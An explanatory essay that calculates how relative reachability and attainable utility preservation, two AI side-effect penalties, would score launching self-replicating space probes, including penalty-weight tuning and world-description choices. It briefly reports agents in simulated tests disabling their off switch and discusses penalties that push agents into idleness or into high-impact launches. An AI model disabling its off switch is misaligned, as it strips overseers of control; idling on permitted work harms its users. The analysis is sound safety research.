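# How relative reachability and attainable utility preservation would score the launch of self-replicating space probes

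## The two measures, the launch, and what counts as a high score

Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) are two formulas meant to make an AI system avoid large unintended effects. Each gives a side-effect penalty, which designers subtract from the system's reward and which grows with how much the system's action changes the world or its own options. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) introduced RR, and *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced AUP. Both groups tested their formulas in simulated worlds a few squares across, where the accidents are small, such as a broken vase or a crate stuck in a corner.

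Launching a self-replicating interstellar probe is an extreme case. The probe would copy itself at each star it reached, so one launch could permanently change a large part of the galaxy. A useful side-effect penalty should be large here. It is less obvious than it looks whether RR or AUP would give a large penalty, and whether that penalty would stop the launch. Nobody appears to have published the calculation, so the evidence has to come from the published definitions, thought experiments that researchers have debated, and experiments in small simulated worlds. Every score for a probe launch in the sections below is an original calculation under stated assumptions.

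### Why designers want a side-effect penalty

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that chooses one action per time step and then receives a number called the reward. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment, and the reward function sets the reward for each action in each state. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Each time step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% as much as the same reward now.

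The usual example of a side effect is a broken vase. A designer rewards a robot for getting from one point to another as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward function has no term for vases, so the robot knocks it over, although a detour would have taken only a little longer. The designer didn't want the vase broken but didn't think to mention it. Outside a narrow setting, a designer can't realistically list every such thing in advance.

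Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated game in which the designer writes a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designer fixes the mistakes. But correcting the reward function does not always undo the damage. If a factory robot smashes an expensive machine, many goals become unreachable, very likely including the one its designers had in mind, and a better reward function the next day will not restore the machine. The same argument applies to a spacecraft that nobody can recall.

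A flat ban on irreversible actions would be too strict. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to make an omelette. It has to break eggs, so under such a ban it would never make the omelette, however high the reward. A penalty is more flexible because the designer can balance it against the task reward by choosing the penalty weight, a multiplier on the penalty (beta in the RR paper, lambda in the AUP paper). At a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase is greater than the value of the few seconds the robot saves by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs is less than the reward for the omelette.

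To measure a change, a designer also needs a baseline to compare the result with. The baseline can be the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, or the state that would have resulted if it had not taken its latest action. The last two depend on the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one time step, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

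An older way to measure the change was by how hard it would be to get back from the present state to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that any irreversible action makes the return impossible and so receives the maximum penalty, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. A probe launch would therefore receive the same penalty as a broken vase.

RR and AUP both replace that single comparison with many. RR measures how much less easily the agent can reach each possible state than it could from the baseline, then averages that loss over all states. An action that closes off many states therefore scores higher than one that closes off a few, and an action that only opens up new states scores zero.

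Attainable utility preservation measures how much an action changes the agent's attainable utility for each of a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than its main one. Attainable utility is the total discounted reward the agent would collect for a goal by pursuing that goal optimally from now on. The measure counts gains as well as losses, so it can penalize an agent for becoming more capable.

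Under certain conditions, AUP is equivalent to RR if it has one auxiliary goal for each state and counts only losses. But a designer who uses AUP has to pick the auxiliary goals, and the agent's ability to achieve a goal unrelated to distant stars may hardly change when probes leave for them.

### What a self-replicating probe is

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that mines raw material where it arrives and builds copies of itself, which travel on and do the same. People also call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century. Most writing about these probes belongs to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They make the absence of any sign of other civilizations more puzzling, because if one had launched a probe, its descendants ought to be here by now.

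That puzzle depends on how much can follow from a single launch. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, stress that one civilisation is enough for the argument, since its probes would keep making more probes until they covered most of the galaxy, in far less time than the galaxy's age of about 13 billion years. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that a probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cross 100 light-years in about 10,000 years and the galaxy's disk in about 10 million. If the launcher sends one probe to each of some 10,000 nearby systems, and each successful probe builds only two or three others, the total reaches between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. These order-of-magnitude estimates assume that the copying works.

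Nobody has built a self-replicating space probe. Elon Musk has presented the idea as part of SpaceX's vision, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). In October 2026, he wrote that civilisation would be doing wonderfully if it were exploring the galaxy with such probes by 2100. Semana's *Elon Musk reaccionó a una predicción de Larry Page sobre el futuro*, which reported the remark, adds that humanity has no system that can reproduce on its own in space. Research on how to launch the probes is equally far from producing hardware. For instance, Osmanov (2026), in *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes*, calculates how fast a spinning neutron star could launch probes less than a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

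Engineers disagree about how long this will last. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, regards self-replication as a near-term capability that may arrive before interstellar propulsion. Ellery expects practical interstellar propulsion within half a century and prefers the Moon as the manufacturing site.

In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Peter Marinko (2026) accepts that physics allows such probes. He thinks the difficulty lies in the step where the probe "mines local material and builds a copy", which most accounts cover in one sentence. Ore refining on Earth relies on gravity, water and air, and a furnace needs a heat-proof lining made in another furnace. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a replicating factory could make 90–96% of its own parts and would get the rest from home. Marinko objects that the rest are the hardest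 parts to make, including computer chips, precision bearings and wire insulation. The probe must also still work after a voyage of tens of thousands of years, and engineers have almost no experience of machines older than about fifty years.

Readers answered some of this, and in a follow-up, *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), Marinko conceded that carbon is plentiful in space and that a probe could melt nickel-iron with magnetic fields instead of a crucible. The problem of the chips remained unsolved. One reader had suggested a factory ship that travels from star to star and builds probes that do not copy themselves. Marinko liked the idea but pointed out that the ship could build probes only until its imported parts ran out. Marinko has since begun a part-by-part audit of a complete design, which may narrow the disagreement. Neither side yet has a full account of the process.

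The engineering affects the scores because both formulas depend on the agent's predictions about what an action will cause. If the agent thinks the copying will probably fail, the expected loss of options is smaller, and so is the penalty. A factory ship carrying fifty probes would also score differently from a replication process with no natural end. The calculations below assume the launch works.

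### Three launches

How much a launch changes depends on whether the craft can copy itself and whether the launcher keeps control of it. Three cases separate these factors.

An inert probe is a single spacecraft that cannot copy itself and that nobody can recall. It serves as a control in the comparison because its departure is irreversible but has almost no further consequences. NASA has sent five similar craft on paths out of the solar system: Pioneers 10 and 11, Voyagers 1 and 2, and New Horizons (Plait, *NASA has launched five interstellar missions*, 2026). A private project, Fermi Explorer, plans to send a craft of 100 to 200 kilograms to Alpha Centauri by 2029 (Wall, *Nonprofit wants to launch 80,000-year mission to Alpha Centauri in 2029*, 2026). The flight would take about 80,000 years, and the team has yet to build the craft.

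Commanded probes copy themselves and obey the launcher after launch. Ivliev assumes roughly this kind of probe when writing that the launching civilisation "retains termination authority on each node". This is a strong assumption, because an order takes more than four years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy.

Independent probes copy themselves according to a fixed program, and nobody can recall or redirect them. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman had this kind in mind when they warned that unconstrained replication could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy, and argued that advanced civilisations might refuse to build such machines for that reason. Ellery has proposed a built-in cap on the number of copying cycles, which Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*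 describes as a guard against runaway growth. A cap limits how far the probes spread, but they are still independent rather than commanded probes if the launcher cannot stop them before they reach it.

### A world with sixteen outcomes

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute exact RR for anything much more complex than a small grid, because the calculation covers every pair of states. The galaxy is far more complex, so the comparison needs a simplified model world that keeps only the features that matter.

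This one contains a vase, which is either intact or broken, and three remote star systems, each either untouched or converted, meaning that probes have mined it and built copies of themselves there. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 lasting outcomes. At the start, the vase is intact and all three systems are untouched. No action mends the vase or restores a converted system.

The agent can break the vase at any time, and it can already launch, so all 16 outcomes are open to it before it does anything. If it first had to acquire rockets, it would gain options along the way, which would affect the scores because RR and AUP treat gains differently.

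The inert probe flies off and leaves the vase and the three systems as they were. Commanded probes convert only the systems the launcher tells them to. Independent probes convert all three systems, whatever the launcher does afterwards.

The model galaxy has only three systems. Each additional system doubles the number of outcomes, and with Ivliev's 10,000 nearby targets the number would have more than 3,000 digits. The model also omits many details that a designer might want to count as part of the state, such as the spacecraft's location or the agent's remaining fuel. Both measures are sensitive to such choices, so the figures from this model are useful mainly for comparing actions.

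### What "high impact" could mean

A penalty can be high on the measure's own scale. RR runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 only when an action puts nearly every state out of reach. With the scaling Turner and colleagues normally use, AUP is 1 when an action reduces the attainable utility of every auxiliary goal to zero, and it can exceed 1 if the action raises attainable utility enough.

A penalty can also be high compared with the penalty for an ordinary accident, which here is a broken vase. This comparison is necessary because the old measure of how hard it is to return to an earlier state would give an irreversible launch the highest possible score, but would give the broken vase the same score. That makes it of little use to a designer who is willing to tolerate an occasional broken vase but wants to prevent the launch.

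If doing nothing brings neither reward nor penalty, the agent holds back from launching only when the penalty, which is the penalty weight times the score, exceeds the reward for launching. In several of the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the task reward was 50 and the weights ranged from 0.1 to 300. At a weight of 30, a single RR penalty is at most 30, so the agent goes ahead even if launching closes off nearly every state. At a weight of 100, any score above 0.5 stops it.

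Turner and colleagues encountered the same threshold. In their worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty was therefore 1, which left the agent with 1 minus the weight. With a weight above 1, it never finished the task. At their default weight of 0.67, it kept 0.33 and finished, even though a scaled penalty of 1 meant losing every auxiliary goal.

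They suggest that a designer can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. This is sensible advice for a factory robot, but if the job is the launch itself, the designer will lower the weight until the agent can launch the probes.

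## Calculating the relative reachability score

RR uses the reachability of one state from another, which Krakovna and colleagues write as R(x; y). In its undiscounted form, R(x; y) is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from state x to state y. If each action has only one possible result, R(x; y) is 1 when some sequence of actions leads from x to y and 0 otherwise. A discounted form gives less credit to states that take longer to reach. The scores below are original calculations that use the undiscounted form.

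The older unreachability measure uses R only once:

unreachability = 1 − R(present state; baseline state)

With the starting state as the baseline, breaking a vase and launching independent probes both make R equal to 0, so both get the maximum score of 1. An agent that has already broken the vase would get no additional penalty for launching the probes. According to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of both groups' experiments, this insensitivity to the size of an effect comes from the measure itself, and no choice of baseline removes it.

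RR repeats the comparison for every state:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here sₜ is the agent's state at time t, and s′ₜ is the baseline state at the same time. S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state s in S. The difference inside the brackets is how much easier s is to reach from the baseline state than from the agent's current state. Taking the maximum of that difference and 0 discards any gain in reachability, so making some states easier to reach cannot offset making others harder to reach. The agent's reward at each step is rₜ − β × d, where rₜ is the task reward and β is the penalty weight.

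In the first version of the paper, Krakovna and colleagues added up the losses without dividing by the number of states. Leaving out the division changes the size of every score but not the ratio between two scores in the same world, and that ratio matters most when scoring a launch.

### Scores in the model world

In the model world, S contains the 16 outcomes for the vase and the three star systems. The baseline is the starting state, from which the agent can reach all 16.

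Breaking the vase puts the 8 outcomes with an intact vase out of reach. The other 8 remain reachable, because the agent can still convert any combination of systems. The score is 8/16, or 0.5.

Once independent probes have converted all three systems, the agent can choose only whether to break the vase, so 2 outcomes remain and 14 are lost. The score is 14/16, or 0.875.

An inert probe changes neither the vase nor the systems and scores 0. Commanded probes also score 0 as long as the launcher can stand them down, since all 16 outcomes are still available after they leave. If the launcher later orders the conversion of one system, that action scores 0.5, the same as breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues note that reachability does not account for the reward lost in reaching a state, so commanded probes would score 0 even if standing them down meant losing a great deal of reward.

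The method agrees with an example from Krakovna and colleagues that has two vases and therefore four states. Breaking one vase scores 1/2. Breaking both leaves one of the four states reachable, which scores 3/4.

The launch's score is proportional to the probability that the probes convert everything. If there is a 1% chance that commanded probes stop obeying and do so, each of the 14 outcomes with at least one untouched system is reachable with a probability of 99% instead of 100%. The launch then scores 0.00875, less than a fiftieth of the score for a broken vase. If independent probes have a 50% chance of failing to copy themselves and leaving the systems untouched, their launch scores 0.4375. An agent that shared Marinko's doubts about self-replication could therefore give the launch a lower score than a vase that is certain to break.

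### Why the score levels off

The model world has only three systems, but the result extends to any number. Suppose the world consists of n independent yes-or-no facts, and the agent can at first settle each of them either way. There are 2ⁿ outcomes. An action that permanently fixes k of the facts leaves the other n − k open, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ outcomes remain. The share that remains is 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ/2ⁿ = 2⁻ᵏ, and the score is

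d = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

The total number of facts cancels out of the score. The score is 0.5 for fixing one fact, 0.75 for two, 0.875 for three and about 0.999 for ten. A launch that converts a billion systems scores 1 minus a number with about 300 million zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Standard double-precision arithmetic would round the score to exactly 1 from the 54th system onward.

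Any launch of this kind will therefore score less than twice as much as breaking a vase. Increasing the number of systems from three to a billion raises the score by just under 0.125, which is a quarter of the score for the vase.

This levelling off is compatible with the aim of Krakovna and colleagues. They wanted a penalty that accumulates, so that a second irreversible action always raises the total, and RR has this property, unlike unreachability. They did not require the total to grow in proportion to the damage, and here each further fact adds half as much as the one before.

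The order of events also affects the penalty. If the vase is already broken, launching independent probes reduces the remaining outcomes from 8 to 1, a loss of 7 out of 16, so the launch adds 0.4375 instead of 0.875. The broken vase halves the penalty for converting three star systems, although the two events are unrelated. Every irreversible event lowers the penalty for later ones in the same way, because the formula still divides by all 16 outcomes, including those that no action can bring back.

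A later version of the method has the same weakness. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that she had since derived a penalty from the idea that an agent may have to carry out unknown future tasks in the same environment. This penalty is equivalent to RR in worlds where each action has only one possible result, including the model world.

### What this means for the penalty weight

At a penalty weight of β, the penalty is β/2 for breaking the vase and slightly less than β for the largest possible launch. An agent that will break a vase for a given reward will therefore launch any number of probes for twice that reward. In the model world, where the probes convert three systems, the break-even point is 1.75 times the reward. For example, at a weight of 60, the agent breaks a vase for any reward above 30, converts three systems for any reward above 52.5, and converts a billion systems for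 a reward of 60.

These figures count each penalty once. Under some baselines, the agent receives the penalty again at every later step, which multiplies both penalties by the same factor if the two actions happen at the same time.

The problem is sharper when the agent can do one job in two ways. Suppose a modest plan earns a reward of 50 and breaks a vase, for a penalty of 0.5, while an ambitious plan launches the probes, earns 90, and converts so many systems that its penalty is practically 1. Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), proved in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* that in such cases the agent prefers the higher-impact plan once the penalty weight drops below the extra reward divided by the extra penalty. Here that threshold is 40/0.5, or 80. The agent does nothing at weights above 100, chooses the modest plan between 80 and 100, and launches the probes below 80.

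A designer who lowers the weight step by step, as Turner and colleagues advise, could easily miss that range. If the weight starts at 300 and is halved each time, the agent does nothing at 300 and 150, then launches at 75. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that lowering the weight in fixed steps can take an agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. If the ambitious plan's reward were more than 100, no weight would make the agent choose the modest one.

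TurnTrout also worked out how large the gap between plans has to be for this tuning to be safe. Each plan has a value from 0 to 1. Suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in value by at least 0.3. Once the weight is low enough that a reasonable plan is sure to have won, the designer can then lower it to a third of that level before any catastrophe could win. That factor of three is ten times 0.3. RR's ratio of just under two gives a factor of less than 0.6, so it doesn't guarantee that a reasonable plan wins first.

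The limit of two applies only when the reasonable plan does something irreversible. If that plan does the job without permanently changing anything, it scores 0, and a weight higher than the reward for launching prevents the launch without affecting the job. RR works well in such cases, but many ordinary jobs, including making an omelette, involve irreversible changes.

Donald Hobson, a commenter on TurnTrout's essay, preferred a hard limit on impact to a penalty. In the model world, a limit of 0.5 would work fairly well, because the agent could break the vase or convert one system, but no more. RR ranks these actions in the right order, although it spaces their scores badly. Outside the model, the limit would soon become impractical, because any job that permanently settles ten small matters scores 0.999, more than the 0.875 for converting three star systems.

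### How the description of the world changes the score

The scores depend on which facts define the 16 outcomes. Adding a fifth fact, such as whether the agent has put an object beyond recall, doubles the number of outcomes to 32. An inert probe then settles one fact and scores 0.5, the same as a broken vase, while independent probes settle four and score 0.9375. The fifth fact has to be about the agent's own craft. If it were about any object, it would have been true since the Voyagers left decades ago, and the inert probe would score 0 again.

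A designer could also leave out the remote systems. The vase would then be the only fact left, and the launch would score 0 no matter how many systems the probes convert.

| Facts in the description | Broken vase | Inert probe | Commanded probes | Independent probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase and three systems | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Vase, three systems and recall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9375 |
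| Vase and recall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Vase only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vase in nine possible places, and three systems | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |

The last row shows that a finer description can even reverse the order. Suppose an intact vase can stand in any of nine places, while a broken vase counts as one condition wherever the pieces lie. The vase then has ten possible conditions, and the world has 80 outcomes. Breaking the vase removes nine tenths of these outcomes, and the launch still removes seven eighths. Breaking the vase now scores higher than the launch because the designer described the vase in more detail.

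The calculation could leave out remote star systems without anyone deciding to exclude them. To keep it manageable, Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative set of states that the agent knows about. They acknowledge that while the agent is still learning, it receives no penalty for making states it is unaware of unreachable. Those could easily include the states of an unsurveyed star system. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object more generally that RR requires a fully observed environment, a condition that hardly any real environment meets. A launcher on Earth could observe a distant system only as it was years or centuries earlier.

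Adding as much detail as possible doesn't solve this. AXRP host Daniel Filan pointed out to Krakovna that if reaching a state meant returning every air molecule to its old position, nothing would ever be reachable again. At that level of detail, crossing a room settles far more than 54 facts, so it would score the same as the launch. Lindner and colleagues describe the result as an incentive to do nothing. When ordinary actions all carry a heavy penalty, the agent stays idle until the designer lowers the weight, and then the penalty no longer separates harmless changes from harmful ones. They add that an advanced system may change how it represents the world to make better predictions, and then the designer would no longer control the level of detail.

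Krakovna told Filan that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to people. If people care whether a vase is red or green, the description should include its colour but not the positions of its molecules. She hopes that an agent trained on human tasks will learn suitable features by itself, but she has not tested this. Under her rule, the probes' score depends on whether people care what happens to star systems they will never visit. A household robot would be unlikely to learn from its training that people care about this.

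### Options the launcher gains or never had

RR counts the agent's own options, so the score of 0.875 assumes that the agent could have converted any combination of the three systems. If it could affect them only through a single launch of independent probes, which converts all three, it could reach just 4 of the 16 outcomes before the launch: all systems untouched or all converted, each with the vase intact or broken. Launching the probes or breaking the vase would each leave 2 of those 4 outcomes, so both actions would score 2/16, or 0.125. Adding a billion more systems to the same launch would lower both scores but leave them equal, because the agent would still give up only one choice with either action.

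Because RR counts only losses, it also gives no penalty to a launch that extends the launcher's reach. Suppose commanded probes can leave today or not at all, and the baseline is what happens if the agent does nothing today. Under the baseline, the systems stay untouched and the agent can reach only 2 outcomes. If it launches, it can reach all 16. It has lost nothing, so RR is 0, even though the agent now controls what happens to three star systems.

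Krakovna and colleagues also tested a version that replaces max(difference, 0) with the absolute value of the difference, so that gains in reachability count as much as losses. The same launch then scores 14/16, or 0.875. If the probes leaving today are independent instead, 2 outcomes with untouched systems become unreachable and 2 with converted systems become reachable, so the score is 0.25, up from 0.125 when only losses count. Breaking the vase scores 0.0625 either way, so the launch's penalty is four times the vase's with absolute values, instead of twice.

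This result depends on the deadline. If the probes could leave just as well tomorrow, doing nothing today would keep all 16 outcomes open, and launching commanded probes would score 0 in both versions. Without discounting, an agent gains nothing by taking an option now that it could take later.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that, in a simulated test, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents given the absolute version left it alone. It also reports that the absolute version can do more to impede desirable change. For example, an agent that rescues a vase from the end of a conveyor belt can be penalised for keeping open some options that would otherwise have disappeared.

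### Repairs that need a value judgement

With equal weight on every outcome, RR cannot distinguish ruining something from protecting it. Suppose the agent destroys its own launch equipment and can never build more. All three systems will stay untouched, so only 2 of the 16 outcomes remain reachable, and the agent gets 0.875, the same score as launching. Schimpf and Fluri criticize RR more generally for not separating good high-impact actions from bad ones.

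People value access to some states much more than to others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state in the sum and learning the weights from human feedback. Weighting separates the two cases. If outcomes with all three systems untouched carry 90% of the total weight and outcomes with all three converted carry 1%, the launch scores 0.99 and destroying the launch equipment scores 0.1.

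Weights are less effective at making the penalty for the launch much larger than the penalty for breaking the vase. The vase penalty equals the total weight on outcomes where the vase is intact. No penalty can exceed 1, so for the launch penalty to be ten times the vase penalty, those outcomes can carry at most 10% of the weight. At least 90% must then go to outcomes where the vase is broken, which is an odd choice for someone who would rather keep it. With these weights, an agent that locked the vase away so that it could never break would also incur a penalty of at least 0.9.

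Another fix uses a variant that Krakovna and colleagues devised for very large state spaces. It gives partial credit for reaching a state that resembles the target, equal to e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the two states on a scale the designer chooses. Suppose each fact on which two outcomes differ adds 0.1 to the distance. An outcome that is wrong in one fact then earns about 0.905, where ordinary RR would give 0. Breaking the vase scores 0.048, and converting three systems scores 0.136. The launch's score passes ten times the vase's when 14 systems are converted and levels off at about 21 times. A distance of 0.01 per fact would raise that ceiling to about 200. The variant can therefore produce the kind of gap TurnTrout asked for, but only if the designer decides how much one more converted system matters.

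Krakovna doubts that anyone can avoid such decisions. She told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, and that those values could enter through the description of the world, the weights, or both. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and changing the penalty weight cannot correct that. Schimpf and Fluri add that people can assign well-judged values to only a small part of a practically infinite number of states. Few of the states that people can value well are likely to concern distant star systems.

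Krakovna also mentioned that a designer could count sets of states instead of single states. The model world has eight natural sets, one for each possible answer to each of the four facts, such as all the outcomes where the vase is intact. Breaking the vase closes off one of the eight sets and scores 0.125. Launching independent probes closes off three and scores 0.375. In a world with a billion systems, the launch would score a billion times as much as breaking the vase, so the score would no longer level off. Someone has to choose the sets, though, and if none of them concern remote systems, the launch would again score 0. Reaching a chosen set of states is an auxiliary goal of the kind AUP uses.

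## Calculating the attainable utility score under different auxiliary goals

In the model world, the AUP score for an independent launch can range from 0 to 1, depending on which auxiliary goals the designer chooses. The scores below are original calculations from the published formula. They ignore delay unless a discount factor appears.

### The formula

The formula expresses attainable utility through Q-values, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's attainable utility for auxiliary goal i when it must first take action a in state s. Turner and colleagues compare this with the Q-value of the no-op, written ∅, and add up the differences over all the auxiliary goals:

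PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The vertical bars mean that a gain counts as much as a loss of the same size.

This sum depends on the units of the goals. Doubling every reward in an auxiliary goal doubles its Q-values, although the agent would pursue the goal in exactly the same way. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by the total the agent could attain after one step of doing nothing:

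SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent's full reward is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. The AUP scores here are values of PENALTY/SCALE, before the weight. If all the auxiliary goals start with the same attainable utility, the score is the average fraction by which the action changes them. If they don't, a goal with an attainable utility of 10 counts ten times as much as a goal with an attainable utility of 1.

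Krakovna and colleagues treat relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as two versions of the same kind of measure. Each starts with a list of things that could be valuable, calculates how much the action changes the agent's access to each one, and takes a weighted sum of the changes.

AUP becomes RR when each state has its own goal and only losses in attainable utility count. Each goal gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches its state. In the model world this makes 16 goals, each with an attainable utility of 1. An independent launch reduces that to 0 for 14 of them, so the score is 14/16, or 0.875, the same as under RR.

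### Random goals in the model world

By default, Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary goals, each a randomly drawn reward function that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The hope, as Turner (2022) explains in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, is that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one, which nobody has managed to write down.

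Suppose each random goal gives each of the model world's 16 outcomes an independent value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent pursuing the goal would bring about the highest-valued outcome it can still reach. If it can reach m outcomes, the highest value is m/(m + 1) on average, which is 1/2 for one outcome, 2/3 for two, 8/9 for eight and 16/17 for sixteen.

Breaking the vase reduces the available outcomes from 16 to 8, so the average attainable utility falls from 0.941 to 0.889. Dividing the loss of 0.052 by 0.941 gives a score of about 0.056. An independent launch leaves 2 outcomes and an average of 0.667, so it scores about 0.29. The inert probe and the commanded probes leave all 16 outcomes open and score 0.

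These scores are lower than RR's 0.5 and 0.875 because under a random goal, one outcome can substitute for another. Under RR, each goal has only one acceptable outcome, so all of its value is lost if that outcome becomes unreachable. For half of the random goals, the best of the 16 outcomes has a broken vase, so breaking the vase doesn't reduce their attainable utility. For the other half, one of the 8 remaining outcomes is usually nearly as good. Even the launch doesn't reduce attainable utility for one random goal in eight.

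Scores will vary around these averages from one set of 30 random goals to another. In about two thirds of sets, the launch would score between 0.25 and 0.34 and the broken vase between 0.04 and 0.07, so 30 goals are enough to rank the two actions reliably.

In general, if an action reduces the choice from M outcomes to m, the average score is

(M − m) / (M × (m + 1))

With n star systems, M is 2ⁿ⁺¹. The launch leaves 2 outcomes, because the agent can still choose whether to break the vase. The launch's average score is therefore 1/3 − 2/(3M), which is 0.292 for three systems and 0.333 for ten, and stays below one third however many systems the designer adds.

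The launch's score levels off, as it did under RR, but the score for breaking the vase is now 1/(M + 2), which shrinks towards 0 as the number of outcomes grows. This is because when there are thousands of outcomes, losing half of them barely reduces how well a random goal can be achieved. The launch therefore scores 5.25 times as much as the vase with three systems and about 680 times as much with ten, whereas under RR the ratio never reached 2. TurnTrout's tuning argument required a ratio of at least 10, which random-goal AUP reaches with four systems.

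This makes the penalty weight much easier to set. In the earlier example, the modest plan earns 50 and breaks the vase, while the ambitious plan earns 90 and launches independent probes. With three systems, the agent does nothing at weights above 900, chooses the modest plan between about 170 and 900, and launches the probes below about 170. A designer who repeatedly halves the weight can't skip a range that wide. Under RR in the same world, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to launching as the weight falls.

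### Whether the default weight stops the launch

At Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67, the random-goal penalty for the launch is 0.67 × 0.29, or about 0.20. If the launch is the task and earns a reward of 1, the agent still gets about 0.80 after the penalty, so it launches the probes. Preventing the launch would take a weight above 3.4 with three systems, and above 3 with any larger number of systems.

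A smaller penalty can still change the agent's behavior if the agent has another way to do its job. At the paper's default discount factor of 0.996, each step of delay reduces the reward by about 0.4%. To avoid a penalty of 0.20, the agent would accept a penalty-free alternative that took up to 54 steps longer. To avoid the penalty for breaking the vase, it would accept up to 9 extra steps. In the gridworld tests, the agent could usually reach its goal by a slightly longer route, but an agent whose job is to explore nearby stars might have no comparable alternative.

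### How the form of the random goals affects the result

The launch scores as high as 0.29 because the model world contains so little. After the launch, the vase is the only thing left to decide. A real home contains far more than ten yes-or-no facts, but even with ten, the launch would leave 1,024 possible outcomes, and the best of these would be worth 0.999 on average across random goals. The launch's score would then fall to about 0.0009. That is still seven times the score for breaking the vase, but at the default weight the agent would not wait even one step to avoid the launch.

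The score is also low if the probes leave a few systems untouched. A launch that converts all but ten of a billion systems leaves 2,048 outcomes, counting the vase, and scores about 0.0005. With this kind of random goal, the score depends mainly on how many outcomes remain, and ten untouched systems leave enough to keep it low.

This odd way of valuing a galaxy comes from treating every outcome as unrelated to every other. Unlike most goals people hold, a random goal of this kind might give a value of 0.9 to an outcome with an intact vase and 0.1 to an outcome that differs only in the vase.

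A designer could instead give random values to the two possible answers to each fact and add up the values of the answers that hold. A fact contributes 2/3 on average while both answers are open, and 1/2, a quarter less, once an action fixes the answer. Breaking the vase then scores 1/16, or about 0.063, and the independent launch scores 3/16, or about 0.19. The launch's score is the vase's score multiplied by the number of systems converted, so converting a billion systems scores a billion times as much as breaking one vase. With ten facts at home and three systems, the launch scores 0.058 instead of 0.0009.

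These goals make the score proportionate, but it is still small. It can't exceed 0.25, so stopping a launch worth 1 would take a weight above 4.

The zero point of the auxiliary goals also affects the score. Turner and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every reward in an auxiliary goal leaves the penalty unchanged, but a positive constant raises the total by which they divide the penalty. If the random values for the 16 outcomes ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, every goal would rank the outcomes as before, yet the launch's score would fall from 0.29 to 0.14.

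To avoid this, they suggest dividing instead by the penalty for some mild action. Turner had used that method in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that first proposed AUP. There the mild action is sending a signal to a device that makes one paperclip. The penalty for that action is the unit of impact, and the designer budgets the agent a fixed number of units. Since the task utility in that version runs from 0 to 1, the agent never takes an action that would exceed the budget.

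If breaking the vase is the unit of penalty in the model world, the launch's penalty under random auxiliary goals is 5.25 units, so a budget of 5 rules it out. Launching an inert probe would be a bad unit because its penalty is 0, and scaling would mean dividing by 0. In that case, Turner's rule penalises every action except the no-op, which leaves the agent idle.

### Goals about home

For a near-term agent, Turner expected designers to choose auxiliary goals relevant to its surroundings. The example in the 2018 post is a robot crossing a factory floor, with auxiliary goals related to cleaning or stacking pallets. Turner conjectured that such a robot would move fairly carefully.

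If all the auxiliary goals concern home, an independent launch scores 0, because the probes leave and the vase is as easy to keep intact as before. The score stays 0 however many systems the probes convert and however high the penalty weight is. If the only auxiliary goal is to keep the vase intact, breaking the vase scores 1.

A real launch would use up metal, fuel and factory time, which some goals at home may need. The score would then be above 0, but it would measure only the resources the launch used and not what the probes do afterward, so an inert probe that used the same resources would get the same score.

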